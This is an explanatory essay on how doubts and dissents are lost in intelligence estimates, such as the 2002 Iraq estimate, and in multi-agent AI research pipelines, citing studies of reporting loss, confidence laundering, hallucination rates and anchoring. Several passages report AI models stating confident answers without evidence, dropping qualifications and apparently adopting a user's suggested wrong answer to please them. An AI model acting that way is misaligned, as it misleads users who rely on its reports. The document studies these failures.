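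The committee's clearest example concerns chemical weapons. Analysts regarded a type of tanker truck as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. Largely because such trucks were present, they judged that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. They then relied mainly on that judgment to judge that Iraq had resumed production and held up to 500 metric tons of chemical agent, much of it less than a year old. Readers of the estimate had no way to tell that the evidence for a growing arsenal was mostly the presence of these trucks.

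Suppose that each of three steps in such a chain was 80% likely if the previous one was correct. The chance that the whole chain held would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. An analyst who treated the first two steps as settled would still report 80%. (The conclusion could also be true for some other reason, but then the trucks would not be evidence for it.)

### The dissent on the aluminum tubes

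The agencies' largest dispute over the estimate was about high-strength aluminum tubes that Iraq had been trying to buy since 2001. The CIA believed they were for gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. The Energy Department, which has the government's main nuclear expertise, disagreed. In August 2001 it reported that the tubes had the same alloy, diameter and length as those Iraq had declared to international inspectors for an 81-millimeter rocket. The State Department's intelligence bureau sided with the Energy Department, and the Defense Intelligence Agency sided with the CIA.

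The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional weapons, also supported the CIA, calling the tubes' use in rockets "highly unlikely". The center's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket and said they had never received the Energy Department's report. Their opinion still made CIA analysts more confident. In early September 2002 a CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused, saying it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

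The CIA asked outside contractors for a technical opinion. It gave them a stack of documents on September 16, and they endorsed most of its view the next day without consulting the Energy Department about the documents. The Senate Intelligence Committee did not accept this as a test of the agency's assumptions. The same skepticism would apply to a verifier agent that reads only material chosen by the agent it is checking.

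This dissent was easy to find. The Energy Department's disagreement appeared in the estimate's key judgments, directly after the majority view, and both dissenting agencies explained their reasons at length in separate text boxes. Two things reduced its effect.

First, the estimate said that "most agencies" saw the tubes as compelling evidence of a nuclear program. That majority included two agencies that intercept signals and process satellite images but do not perform all-source analysis. The four agencies that do were split two to two.

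The Energy Department rejected the main evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program but accepted the conclusion, citing weaker evidence such as Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and reports that it had sought uranium in Africa. One of the department's analysts later admitted to the WMD Commission that it "didn't want to come out before the war" and deny that Iraq was rebuilding the program. Only the State Department's bureau dissented from the conclusion, making the count three to one.

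### The dissent on uranium from Niger

The State Department's bureau also called the claim that Iraq was trying to buy uranium in Africa "highly dubious". This objection was meant for the section on Iraq's nuclear program. While formatting the final version, staff split the bureau's text and mistakenly moved the sentence on uranium to an annex along with the discussion of the tubes. It appeared about 60 pages away from the claim it disputed, and the bureau's analysts did not notice the mistake when they reviewed the draft.

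This dissent had some effect. When someone proposed adding the uranium claim to the key judgments, the bureau's analyst objected, and the official in charge left it out. The official also recalled that nobody had argued strongly for including it. A few days later the CIA persuaded the White House to remove the claim from a speech by President Bush because the evidence was weak.

The claim appeared again in the State of the Union address of January 2003, this time attributed to the British government, and no intelligence agency asked for it to be removed. By then the US government had held documents describing the supposed sale for more than three months, and the State Department's bureau had warned that they might be forged. The CIA had not examined them. When the International Atomic Energy Agency received copies, it immediately recognized them as forgeries. One mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday,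 July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday. The Senate Intelligence Committee noted that the same mistake appeared in one of the reports the CIA had received by March 2002.

The two disputes suggest that recording a dissent is not enough, and that printing it next to the claim may not be either, since the objection on the tubes appeared there and did not change the conclusion. Someone could have checked the tubes claim against a rocket specification and the other claim against a calendar, but the procedure for writing an estimate required only that each agency be able to add a footnote.

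### What the public version removed

On October 4, 2002, three days after the classified estimate, the CIA published an unclassified White Paper with nearly the same key judgments. The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two:

| Subject | Classified estimate | White Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons program | "We judge that all key aspects" are active | "All key aspects" are active |
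| Chemical stocks | "Although we have little specific information", probably 100 to 500 metric tons | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Aluminum tubes | Names the Energy Department as disagreeing | "Some believe" the tubes are for conventional weapons |
| Drones | Probably for biological agents, with a footnote by Air Force intelligence disagreeing | "Most analysts believe" they are probably for biological agents |

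The official responsible said he had told his staff to avoid "we" for stylistic reasons, because he did not know whether the paper would appear under the agencies' name. Removing "we judge" made opinions read as facts. Officials said they did not name the agencies that disagreed because they feared Iraq would learn which cover story some American experts found believable.

The White Paper also added that Iraq might use biological weapons "against the U.S. Homeland", a phrase missing from the corresponding judgment in the estimate. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, a committee aide said that neither Tenet nor the official who had overseen the estimate could say who had added it.

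An agent that shortens or polishes a finished report could do the same damage. Phrases such as "one source suggests" look like padding, and an agent that has not seen the evidence cannot tell which ones matter.

### Directive 203

In 2004 Congress ordered regular reviews of whether intelligence products express uncertainty properly. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, issued Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007 and replaced it with a fuller version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive requires analysis to be objective, independent of politics, timely and based on all available sources. It also sets nine standards of tradecraft, the craft of analysis. Analysts must:

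1. describe the quality and credibility of their sources;
2. express their uncertainty and explain its causes;
3. separate information from assumptions and judgments;
4. analyze alternatives;
5. address what matters to the reader and its implications;
6. argue clearly and acknowledge important contrary information;
7. explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones, and tell the reader about significant differences between agencies;
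8. make accurate judgments, without avoiding hard ones for fear of being wrong;
9. use charts, maps and other visual material where it helps.

Several of these standards correspond closely to failures in the Iraq estimate. Under the first standard, ODNI strongly encourages a summary of the whole source base that identifies the sources most important to the key judgments. Such a summary would have shown how much the estimate depended on Curveball. The third standard would have made it harder to present a judgment about trucks as if it were information about chemical weapons.

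Under the fourth, analysts should systematically evaluate competing explanations, especially when uncertainty is high, and name indicators that would make an alternative more or less likely. One way to evaluate the explanations is with a matrix of hypotheses and evidence, described in its own section below.

For likelihood, analysts must use one of two sets of terms:

| Probability | First set | Second set |
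|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The scale makes words comparable but loses detail. "Likely" covers both 56% and 79%, or odds of about 1.3 to 1 and 3.8 to 1. An integrating agent that receives only the word cannot recover the original probability.

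Likelihood describes how probable an event is, while confidence describes the basis for that judgment, such as the quantity and quality of the sources. A forecaster can have high confidence in a 50% estimate that a fair coin will land heads, but low confidence in a 50% estimate that a horse they know nothing about will win a race. To prevent confusion, ODNI prohibits putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

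The Iraq estimate already gave confidence levels of "high" for biological weapons and "moderate" for the nuclear program. It did not define these levels, and they did not prevent the errors.

### A product that displays disagreement

The declassified US assessments of the origins of COVID-19 show how agencies can report an unresolved dispute. In the version ODNI published in October 2021, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which produces National Intelligence Estimates, judged with low confidence that the first human infection most likely came from an infected animal. One agency favored a laboratory-associated incident, with moderate confidence. Three others could not choose between the two without more information. The assessment attributed the split largely to differences in how agencies weighed intelligence reports and scientific publications, and to gaps in both.

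A bare count would have been five to one for an animal origin. Readers could see from the confidence levels that the five considered their own evidence weak and that the one was somewhat surer. They still could not judge who was right, because most of the intelligence remained secret.

ODNI's June 2023 report identified the FBI and the Energy Department as favoring a laboratory-associated incident, for different reasons. The CIA was still undecided. In January 2025 the CIA said, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one, but that both were plausible. Officials said the change came from a new analysis of existing evidence. Because each agency's position was recorded separately, readers could see that one agency had moved from undecided to a weak preference. A single merged verdict might have hidden the change or made it look like a reversal.

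### Whether agencies follow the rules

The 2021 COVID-19 assessment also seems to break one of the rules. Its main finding combines "low confidence" and "most likely" in one sentence, which Directive 203 prohibits.

The problem is wider than one document. A paper from the National Intelligence University, which ODNI (2024) released with parts blacked out, reviewed the use of confidence levels up to April 2019. It found that agencies mostly agreed on three levels (high, moderate and low) but disagreed about what they meant. All the agencies gave most weight to the quality of the sources, and some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Analysts appeared to choose "moderate" by default. Guidance in 2013 and the revised directive of 2015 did not end the confusion, and agencies were still issuing new instructions in December 2018.

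The university's paper also questions whether likelihood and confidence can be fully separated. It gives the example of judging with "low confidence" that an invasion is "almost certain", and calls this nonsensical. Weak evidence cannot justify near certainty, so an agent that fills in the two scales independently can produce combinations that make no sense.

The paper argues for reform and relies on documents and analysts' comments, so it is evidence of confusion but does not measure how often analysts comply. Directive 203 requires every agency to review its products against the standards and report on the results each year. Those reviews could supply a compliance rate, but they would not show whether products that meet the standards are more often correct, which matters more to anyone thinking of copying the standards.

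The rules also depend on the people who enforce them. In May 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, dismissed Mike Collins, the acting chair of the National Intelligence Council, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Weeks earlier, the council had judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the operations of the gang Tren de Aragua in the United States. That judgment contradicted a claim the Trump administration had used to justify deportations.

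Gabbard's office said the dismissals were part of an effort to end the politicization of intelligence. Critics, including Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned that analysts would conclude their jobs depended on agreeing with the president. Both sides appeal to the same standard in Directive 203, independence from political considerations. An analyst who believes someone has violated it can complain to an ombuds, who is supposed to act independently but works in the director's own office.

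## What a subagent's report leaves out

Directive 203 requires analysts to describe their sources and explain their uncertainty. A subagent has no such requirement unless a developer includes one in its instructions, and its report is far shorter than the pages it draws on. Loss at the handoff occurs when one agent has information that matters to the final answer but the next agent doesn't receive it or can't use it. That information may be a fact, its source or a doubt about it.

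Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, separate three questions about a handoff:

- Sufficiency: can this kind of message carry what the decision needs?
- Selection: does the sender pick the relevant evidence?
- Utilization: does the reader draw the right conclusion from what it receives?

Each kind of failure needs a different repair. If a template has room only for a conclusion and a percentage, even a good subagent can't include enough information. A better template won't help if the subagent picks the wrong facts, and improving the template or the subagent won't help if the integrating agent overlooks a sentence in the report.

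### Two agents that each report 50%

Suppose one agent finds which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another finds which type the warehouse delivered. The two types are equally common, and the order and the delivery are independent. The user wants to know whether the delivery matches the order.

Suppose one agent sees which connector type a customer ordered, a second agent sees which type was delivered, and each reports the probability that the two match. The first agent sees an order for type A. The delivered part is equally likely to be A or B, so the agent correctly reports 50%. It would report the same if the order were for type B, and the second agent is in the same position. The integrating agent therefore always receives two reports of 50% and learns nothing from them, although both are perfectly calibrated. If each agent had reported the connector type it saw instead,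 the integrating agent would have known for certain whether they matched.

Chu and Shen measure this kind of loss with a logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster who was certain and right scores 0, one who said 80% scores 0.22 and one who said 50% scores 0.69. The reporting loss compares the best score anyone could achieve from the agents' probabilities with the best score anyone could achieve from their observations:

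reporting loss = R*(P*) − R*(U) = I(Y; U | S, P*)

Y is the outcome, S is the information all the agents share, U is their private observations, and P* is the set of probabilities they would correctly derive from S and their own observations. R* is the lowest average score achievable with S and the information in the brackets. The expression on the right is the conditional mutual information, the amount U would still reveal about Y to someone who already had S and P*.

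For the connectors, R*(P*) is 0.69 and R*(U) is 0, so the loss is 0.69 nats, or one bit. One bit is the answer to a single yes-or-no question, and here it was all there was to learn. The formula already assumes that every agent reports the right probability, so better calibration cannot reduce the loss.

In other cases, nothing is lost. Chu and Shen also tested three agents that each read one instrument on a possibly faulty machine. Each instrument was right 70% of the time, and its mistakes did not depend on the others'. The three probabilities contained everything relevant in the readings, and a pooling formula (explained in the section on overconfident fusion) recovered the exact answer for all 32 combinations of readings. Reporting probabilities therefore works when each observation is a separate clue to the same fact, but fails when the observations have meaning only in combination.

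A harder version of the connector task added a capacity and a temperature rating, which gave 64 combinations of order and product, four for development and 60 for the test. Pooling the probabilities that agents sent gave the right answer in 44 of the 60 test cases, while a language model was right in all 60 when a fixed rule forwarded it the specifications themselves. The two Qwen models reported exactly correct probabilities, so the 16 errors came from the probability format rather than from bad estimates.

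Even a score of 44 out of 60 makes the probability reports look better than they were. Half of the 64 combinations match on the connector, and three-quarters pass each of the other two checks, so only 18 are compatible. An agent that knew nothing about the order or the product and always answered "incompatible" would be right 72% of the time, compared with 73% for the pooled reports.

Chu and Shen then built nine tasks with reporting losses from 0 to 0.69 and measured how much worse the pooled probabilities did than a model that read all the facts. For the larger Qwen model, this gap was within 0.02 of the theoretical loss on every task. The smaller model's gap differed more from the theoretical loss, partly because its own probabilities were inaccurate.

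A subagent that reports only its conclusion can leave out a fact the integrating agent needs. Suppose a user asks whether a drug is likely to help a certain hospital's patients. One subagent finds that the drug worked only in people under 50, and another finds that most of the hospital's patients are over 70. Each might reasonably report "60% likely" based on its own evidence. An integrating agent that merges the two figures will conclude that the drug probably helps. It would not conclude this if the reports included the ages.

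### Choosing what to send

A format that can carry the facts doesn't help if the sender leaves them out. To study how agents choose what to send, Chu and Shen gave one agent a repair manual that listed 16 or 64 error codes and, for each, a yes-or-no decision about servicing the machine. They gave another agent the code that had come up. Messages were limited to 64 tokens in total, so the agent with the manual could not send every entry.

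A program that sent as many rows as would fit led to 74 correct answers out of 100 when the manual holder did not know the code. When the code holder spoke first, the manual holder could send the one row that mattered, and both Qwen models got all 100 right. Having the code holder speak first gave no advantage with small manuals when a program compressed the whole table into a few characters, because every row then fit.

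Language models did worse than the program at filling the space. The program sent seven rows and included the right row in 29 of 100 cases. The larger Qwen model sent 4.9 rows on average and included the right row in 19 cases. The smaller one sent 2.8 and included it in 10. The models' instructions had suggested at most five rows.

The order task showed a similar effect. In one arrangement the agents spoke in turn, and the first speaker had a limit of 21 tokens and a guideline to state at most two facts. It had three relevant facts, which would have taken 19 tokens. The order's temperature requirement was missing from 40 of 60 exchanges with the larger model and 46 of 60 with the smaller. In this arrangement, a needed fact was missing in every case the models answered wrongly, and the same models answered all of those cases correctly once they had the complete facts. A developer who asks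 subagents for "the top three findings" likewise risks losing a needed finding when there are four.

In a research pipeline, the assignment serves the same purpose as the error code, but the lead agent often learns what matters only when it compares the reports. The ages in the drug example matter only once both are known, and by then the subagents have usually ended. The lead agent can start another subagent, but that subagent has to find the page again.

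The ask-first method also depends on the agents asking. Google's small Gemma model left out the code in 32 of 50 exchanges. It answered 35 of the 50 questions correctly, compared with 37 when the program sent rows blindly.

### Using what arrives

A reader can answer wrongly even when the message is complete. In a larger version of the manual task, the larger Qwen model received the full 1,024-row compressed table and the error code, but answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. Two of the three failures were confident wrong answers. With the same prompt and eight times as much room for reasoning, the model answered all 25 correctly, so the errors came from too little reasoning, not from the message.

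A related failure is that a reader may answer with certainty when it lacks the information it needs. The smaller Qwen model made 18 errors in the manual task when its agents spoke in turn, and in all 18 the error code had never reached the reader. The reader should have given a probability close to 0.5, but in 17 of the 18 it gave 0 or 1. An integrating agent that behaves this way would be certain of a conclusion even when a subagent's report had left out the information needed to reach it.

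These results come from small models solving artificial puzzles with exact answers, and a stronger model would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But the reporting loss depends only on the task and the format, so it applies to any model.

### Uncertainty absorption and confidence laundering

The organization theorists James March and Herbert Simon described the human version of this problem in *Organizations* (1958) and called it uncertainty absorption. Someone in an organization draws an inference from evidence and passes on the inference instead of the evidence. The recipient then has little means of checking the inference and must rely on the sender. The layered judgments about Iraqi trucks are an example.

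Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to AI agents in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*. They define confidence laundering as an agent making a shaky decision and passing it on in a clean form, such as a fluent answer or a neatly filled field, which the next agent then trusts too much.

In one example, an agent chooses among three search queries. It might favor the first with a probability of 95%, or barely prefer it, at 36% against 34% and 30% for the others. It sends the first query either way. The next agent can inspect that query for weaknesses, but any estimate based only on the query must be the same in both cases, because the query doesn't show how close the choice was.

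Shi and colleagues argue that a single confidence score can't fix this, and they propose passing on part of the model's hidden state, the internal numbers from which it produces its text. To test the idea, they had a small model, Qwen-1.5B, answer questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts, with the help of a web search. The model answered each question 20 times. They then grouped the answers by meaning and used how widely the answers were spread as a measure of uncertainty.

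A second program then had to tell uncertain cases from stable ones, given different amounts of information. The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that the program rates a randomly chosen uncertain case as riskier than a randomly chosen stable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the program received | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 0.618 | 70.3% |
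| The answer and an uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| The answer and a written description of the doubt | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| The answer and the hidden state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The program could have learned little about the model's uncertainty from the answer alone. The question's difficulty wouldn't have helped either, since the model was highly uncertain on 78% of the questions labeled easy and 77% of those labeled hard.

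The experiment shows only that this particular score was a poor one, not that a single score is too little. The target was itself a single number, the spread of the 20 answers, cut at a threshold, so anyone who had sent that number along with the answer would have predicted the target perfectly. Shi and colleagues do not explain how they produced the score they tested. By a strict threshold, about 79% of the questions were highly uncertain. If the comparison used that threshold, a program that always answered "uncertain" would have equaled the accuracy of the written description and beaten that of the score.

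The connector example shows that even a perfect probability can leave out everything relevant. The integrating agent also can't tell from a probability alone what to do next. A subagent may report 60% because it found only one page of doubtful quality, or because it found two good pages that disagree. The integrating agent should look for another source in the first case and read the two pages more closely in the second. A single score may be enough for choosing which findings to recheck, but not for combining them or deciding how to recheck them.

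The written description is more practical for most developers, because only a compatible model can read a hidden state and companies that sell access to their models usually don't expose it. In the experiment, the written description recovered a good part of the difference between the score and the hidden state.

### Qualifications that disappear in summaries

Words that limit a claim help only if the summary keeps them. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts, looking for conclusions broader than the study supported, such as a result about the patients in one trial restated as a claim about patients in general. Most of the models overgeneralized even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73% of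 cases.

In a direct comparison, the odds of containing a broad generalization were 4.85 times as high for model summaries as for human ones. This is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If 10% of the human summaries contained a broad generalization, 35% of the model summaries would, and if 30% of the human summaries did, about 68% of the model summaries would.

The models in that study are now old, and the newer evidence is less direct. *SciZoom* (2026) compares abstracts in machine learning and language processing from before and after language models came into wide use. Hedging words such as "may", "suggest" and "possibly" fell 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. Assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" barely changed, going from 9.29 to 9.25.

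This pattern is consistent with writing tools that remove caution without adding boasts. But people wrote the abstracts with an unknown amount of help, and fashions in the field could also have changed. Counting words can't show whether a missing "may" was needed. The finding is a reason to retest current models, but it can't replace that test.

A pipeline can drop a qualification in at least two places, when the subagent condenses the pages it read and when the integrating agent condenses the reports. If each step kept 70% of the qualifications, 49% would reach the user. The real figure may be somewhat higher, because a qualification prominent enough to be kept in the first step is more likely to be kept in the second.

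Current models can also leave out plain facts, sometimes more often than the models they replaced. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Sol omitted key facts more often than its predecessor in a test of answering questions about software, and scored 14 points lower.

### Guesses that look like findings

The losses so far concern doubts that a subagent had or that its sources contained. A subagent can also fail to express doubt when it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 factual questions. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies that models answer without tools, so they can't look anything up, but they can decline to answer.

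In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a "hallucination rate" of 59% and GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives late-October rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

It would be wrong to read these figures as the share of all answers that are false. The company divides the wrong answers by all the answers that were not correct, including refusals:

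hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + refusals)

The rate excludes questions that the model answers correctly. If GPT-6.2 Astra answered 70 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59% would mean that it guessed wrongly on about 18 of the remaining 30 and declined to answer the other 12.

An integrating agent cares more about a different fraction. It sees the answers that a subagent gives and needs to know how many of those are false. This can be worked out for three of the models:

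| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 21% |

(The row for Opus follows from its hallucination rate and its overall score of 48. Artificial Analysis rewards correct answers in that score, penalizes wrong ones and ignores refusals.)

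Opus gave more correct answers than Argon, but about one in five of its answers was false, compared with one in 25 of Argon's. Which model makes the better subagent depends on how the pipeline handles unanswered questions. If the lead agent searches again after a "not found", Argon's refusals do little more than slow the pipeline, whereas a false answer looks like any other finding and doesn't prompt another search. If the pipeline doesn't follow up on a "not found", half of the questions given to Argon stay unanswered.

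The rates vary between models from the same developer. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on an earlier version of the test, the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. On the current version, it rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for its successor. Figures from the two versions should not be mixed, because Argon had a rate of 15% on the older one (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026).

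A subagent with a search engine will have more information than a model working from memory, so its share of false answers should be lower. AA-Omniscience is most relevant when the search turns up nothing useful and the subagent still has to write something. It is an open question whether models guess as readily in that situation as they do on the test.

### The case for short reports

Sending the integrating agent everything the subagents read would remedy the omissions, but it has drawbacks. If ten subagents each read 60,000 tokens of web pages, the integrating agent would receive 600,000 tokens, compared with 10,000 from ten reports of 1,000 tokens each. The pages would fit into the largest context windows of 2026, and GPT-6 Astra's high score on retrieving details suggests that it could locate a given caveat when asked for it. Noticing an unrequested caveat among hundreds of pages is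 harder, and the reader that failed on the full table of 1,024 rows did so even though it was given the exact row to look up.

Compression also saves the integrating agent from reading irrelevant pages, which is one reason to use subagents. A report with a caveat on every line is not much better than one with none, because the reader can't tell which caveats matter.

But shortening messages doesn't always reduce a system's total processing. In the manual task with 1,024 rows, asking first cut the messages from about 244 tokens to 28, but the agents' reasoning raised total processing from about 5,100 tokens to 42,600. Chu and Shen also found a case in which facts were shorter than opinions. The three instrument readings took 24 tokens to send, while the corresponding probability reports took about 34.

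A subagent therefore has good reason not to forward whole pages, but little reason to omit the few facts on which a conclusion depends. Adding "Listed in one undated directory; no filing found" to a director's name takes about a dozen tokens. The section on designs covers formats with a place for such remarks.

### Planting a doubt

A developer can measure this loss directly by adding a stated doubt to a source and checking whether it reaches the final text. The studies above each cover only one part of a research pipeline.

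The test needs a question whose answer depends on one page, and two versions of that page. Both give the same figure, such as the number of people a flood displaced, but one adds that it is a provisional estimate from a single survey. The developer runs the pipeline many times with each version and looks for this caveat in the page the subagent opened, the subagent's report, the integrating agent's draft and the text the user receives after any editing or citation pass.

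Suppose the subagent opens the page in 80 of 100 runs with the doubtful copy, and the doubt appears in 48 reports and 24 final texts. The subagents then keep 60% of the doubts they read, and the later steps keep 50% of those. Overall, the doubt survives in 30% of the runs where the subagent opens the page, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

Further runs can locate the cause. If the doubt rarely appears in the reports, the developer can add a field for it to the template. An improvement would suggest that the old format caused the omission, although the new field also reminds the subagent to look for doubts. If the doubt appears in the reports but not in the final text, the developer can give the integrating agent a short report with the doubt in its first sentence and check whether the final text then includes it.

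The grader, human or model, should accept any wording of the specific doubt, but not a general remark that "figures may vary". Running the pipeline on the unaltered page shows how often it adds such doubts when the page doesn't contain them. The developer should also plant some trivial doubts, such as a note that the page's photographs are undated, because otherwise a pipeline that copies every hedge would get a perfect score.

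Finally, the doubt should affect the conclusions. If the final text mentions the single survey in one paragraph but bases a firm conclusion on the figure in the next, it has repeated the doubt without taking it into account. Asking the integrating agent for a probability with and without the doubt on the page would reveal this, since the probability should be lower when the doubt is included.

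## Anchoring on early or expected findings

Anchoring means giving a finding more weight than its evidence warrants because it came first or because the agent expected it. The term comes from a psychology experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. As Valencia-Clavijo (2025) recounts in *Anchors in the Machine*, people saw an arbitrary number before estimating the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Those who saw 65 gave higher estimates than those who saw 10.

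When an anchor is a number with no bearing on the question, any influence it has is an error. An early finding in a research pipeline usually contains some evidence, so it should have some influence, but it is hard to tell when it has too much.

### The criterion

The order in which evidence arrives should not change the conclusion. The odds formula given earlier satisfies this because multiplication gives the same product in any order. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, one report multiplies the odds by 4, and another halves them. The result is 2 to 1 whichever report comes first. If the reports' mistakes depend on each other, whichever report comes second should count for less, but their combined effect is still the same in either order.

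The order of findings is sometimes informative, as when a June filing supersedes one from March. In that case the evidence is the filing date, which belongs in the report and has the same effect regardless of when the integrating agent reads that report.

A tester can test for anchoring on an expected finding by keeping the reports the same and changing the answer that the plan expects. The integrating agent's conclusion should change only if the plan offers real evidence for that answer. Reordering the reports can't reveal this kind of anchoring, because the expectation is present in every order.

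An agent can reasonably start from prior knowledge, but it anchors if it then counts that knowledge a second time to dismiss new evidence. For example, an agent may have good reason to start with odds of 9 to 1 that a director still serves on a board. If a report of the director's departure divides those odds by 9, after allowing for the chance that the report is mistaken, they fall to even. An agent that stays near 9 to 1 because the report "must be a mistake" has counted its expectation twice. Analysts made this error over Iraq when they read denials as cover stories.

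### Effects that resemble anchoring

Position bias is a preference for a place in the input, regardless of the text there. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) reports that on a two-choice dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose option A 76% of the time, a small Qwen model 21%, and GPT-4o close to 50%. Both position bias and anchoring make conclusions depend on the order of findings, so shuffling the findings can't by itself distinguish the two. An anchor changes how the agent handles what comes later, including which pages it opens and when it stops. Anchoring should therefore have more effect when the agent acts between findings than when it receives them all at once.

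An agent may also defer to a name. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), exchanging only the displayed model name raised the rate at which an orchestrator adopted a subagent's advice from 56.2% to 70.8%. Hiding the name would address this, while reordering the reports would not. (Authority bias in medical agent teams belongs to the next section.)

Searching only for confirmation biases the evidence collected, so the integrating agent could weigh the resulting reports perfectly and still reach the wrong conclusion. Anchoring can cause this kind of search, but the fix is then to change the queries rather than how the agent weighs the reports.

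### The plan and the wording of assignments

Anchoring can begin before any subagent starts. A lead agent with a tentative answer may tell a subagent to "confirm that X wrote the tables" instead of "find out who wrote the tables", and so pass on its expectation.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested a close equivalent of anchoring on an expected finding. Their agents answered questions about fictional people and works by searching a small document collection. In some runs, the user named a wrong answer, admitted to being unsure and asked the agent to check. These prompts lowered accuracy by 15 to 44 percentage points in six of the nine models with usable results and had no detected effect on the other three, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

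The suggestion caused errors at different stages in different models. GPT-5.6 Luna put the suggested name into 79% of its queries, compared with 14% when the user suggested nothing. The search tool matched keywords, so including a name tended to return documents about that person. Evidence for the right answer appeared in the model's search results in only 20.5% of runs, down from 76%. MiniMax M2.5 found the contrary evidence about as often with the suggestion as without it. After opening that evidence, it still gave the suggested wrong answer 45% of the time, compared with 23% without the suggestion.

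Leaving the expected answer out of assignments would avoid this harm, but it would also lose the benefit of correct suggestions. When the user suggested the correct answer, accuracy rose by 2 to 30.5 points. A lead agent with good grounds for its guess could leave them out of the assignment and weigh them against the reports during the merge.

Telling the agent to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis is a less reliable remedy. This instruction raised accuracy by 23 to 40 points in four of the affected models but lowered it by 10.5 points in MiniMax, even though MiniMax opened more contrary evidence. Developers should test such an instruction on the model that will receive it.

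These agents may have trusted the user or tried to please them. A subagent may respond the same way to the lead agent's assignment, since it reads the assignment much as it would read a user's request, but Xiao and Yu did not test this. Asking agents to state their own hypothesis before searching had small and inconsistent effects. That is mildly reassuring about the risk of an agent anchoring on its own plan, but the hypotheses were about fictional people, and an agent has little reason to hold on to such a guess. It might defend a guess about a real company more firmly.

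### The first finding to arrive

Xiao and Yu also ran the most direct test of the effect of order. Each question, such as who directed a fictional symposium in 2003, had three documents supporting the right person, two supporting a wrong one, and other irrelevant documents. The first results page always contained one document for each person and one neutral document. Only the order of the two documents supporting a person changed. The agent had three tool calls, so after one search it could open two documents.

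In a comparison condition, the agent received all five relevant documents in full and had no search tool. The table shows how many percentage points more often a model gave the wrong person's name when that person's document came first.

| Model | While searching | All evidence supplied | Declined to choose while searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 8% |
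| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 53% |
| Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 14% |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 89% |

When the ten models searched for evidence, the effect ranged from 7.6 to 66 points. It was statistically detectable in nine, but Fable 5 returned so many empty responses that even the direction of its effect is uncertain. When the models were given all the evidence, only Qwen3-Next showed a detectable effect.

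The models went wrong in different ways. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 mostly stopped too early. It opened the right document in 58 of 200 runs and never chose the wrong person in those, but it chose the wrong person in 43% of the other 142. MiniMax opened the right document in 181 of 200 runs and still chose the wrong person in 66% of them. An instruction to open both documents might help Opus 5 but would probably do little for MiniMax.

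The experiment partly measures how agents break ties. An agent that had read one document for each person had little reason to prefer either, so GLM-5's tendency not to choose was sensible. Agents given all the documents saw three for one person and two for the other, which gave them a reason to choose. The difference between the two conditions therefore can't be attributed to searching alone.

The order of the documents still had some effect once the models had all the evidence. GPT-5.6 Luna answered correctly in 141 of 200 runs when a correct document came first and in 125 when an incorrect one did. Most of this drop came from runs in which it declined to answer, which the measure of wrong answers doesn't capture.

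An integrating agent that merges a complete batch of reports resembles the models that received everything at once, while one that reads each report on arrival and then decides what to search for next resembles the searching agents. Waiting for the full batch may therefore have reduced anchoring in Anthropic's 2025 system. An asynchronous design, like DeepSeek's, can keep this benefit if it collects reports as they arrive but draws no conclusions until it has them all.

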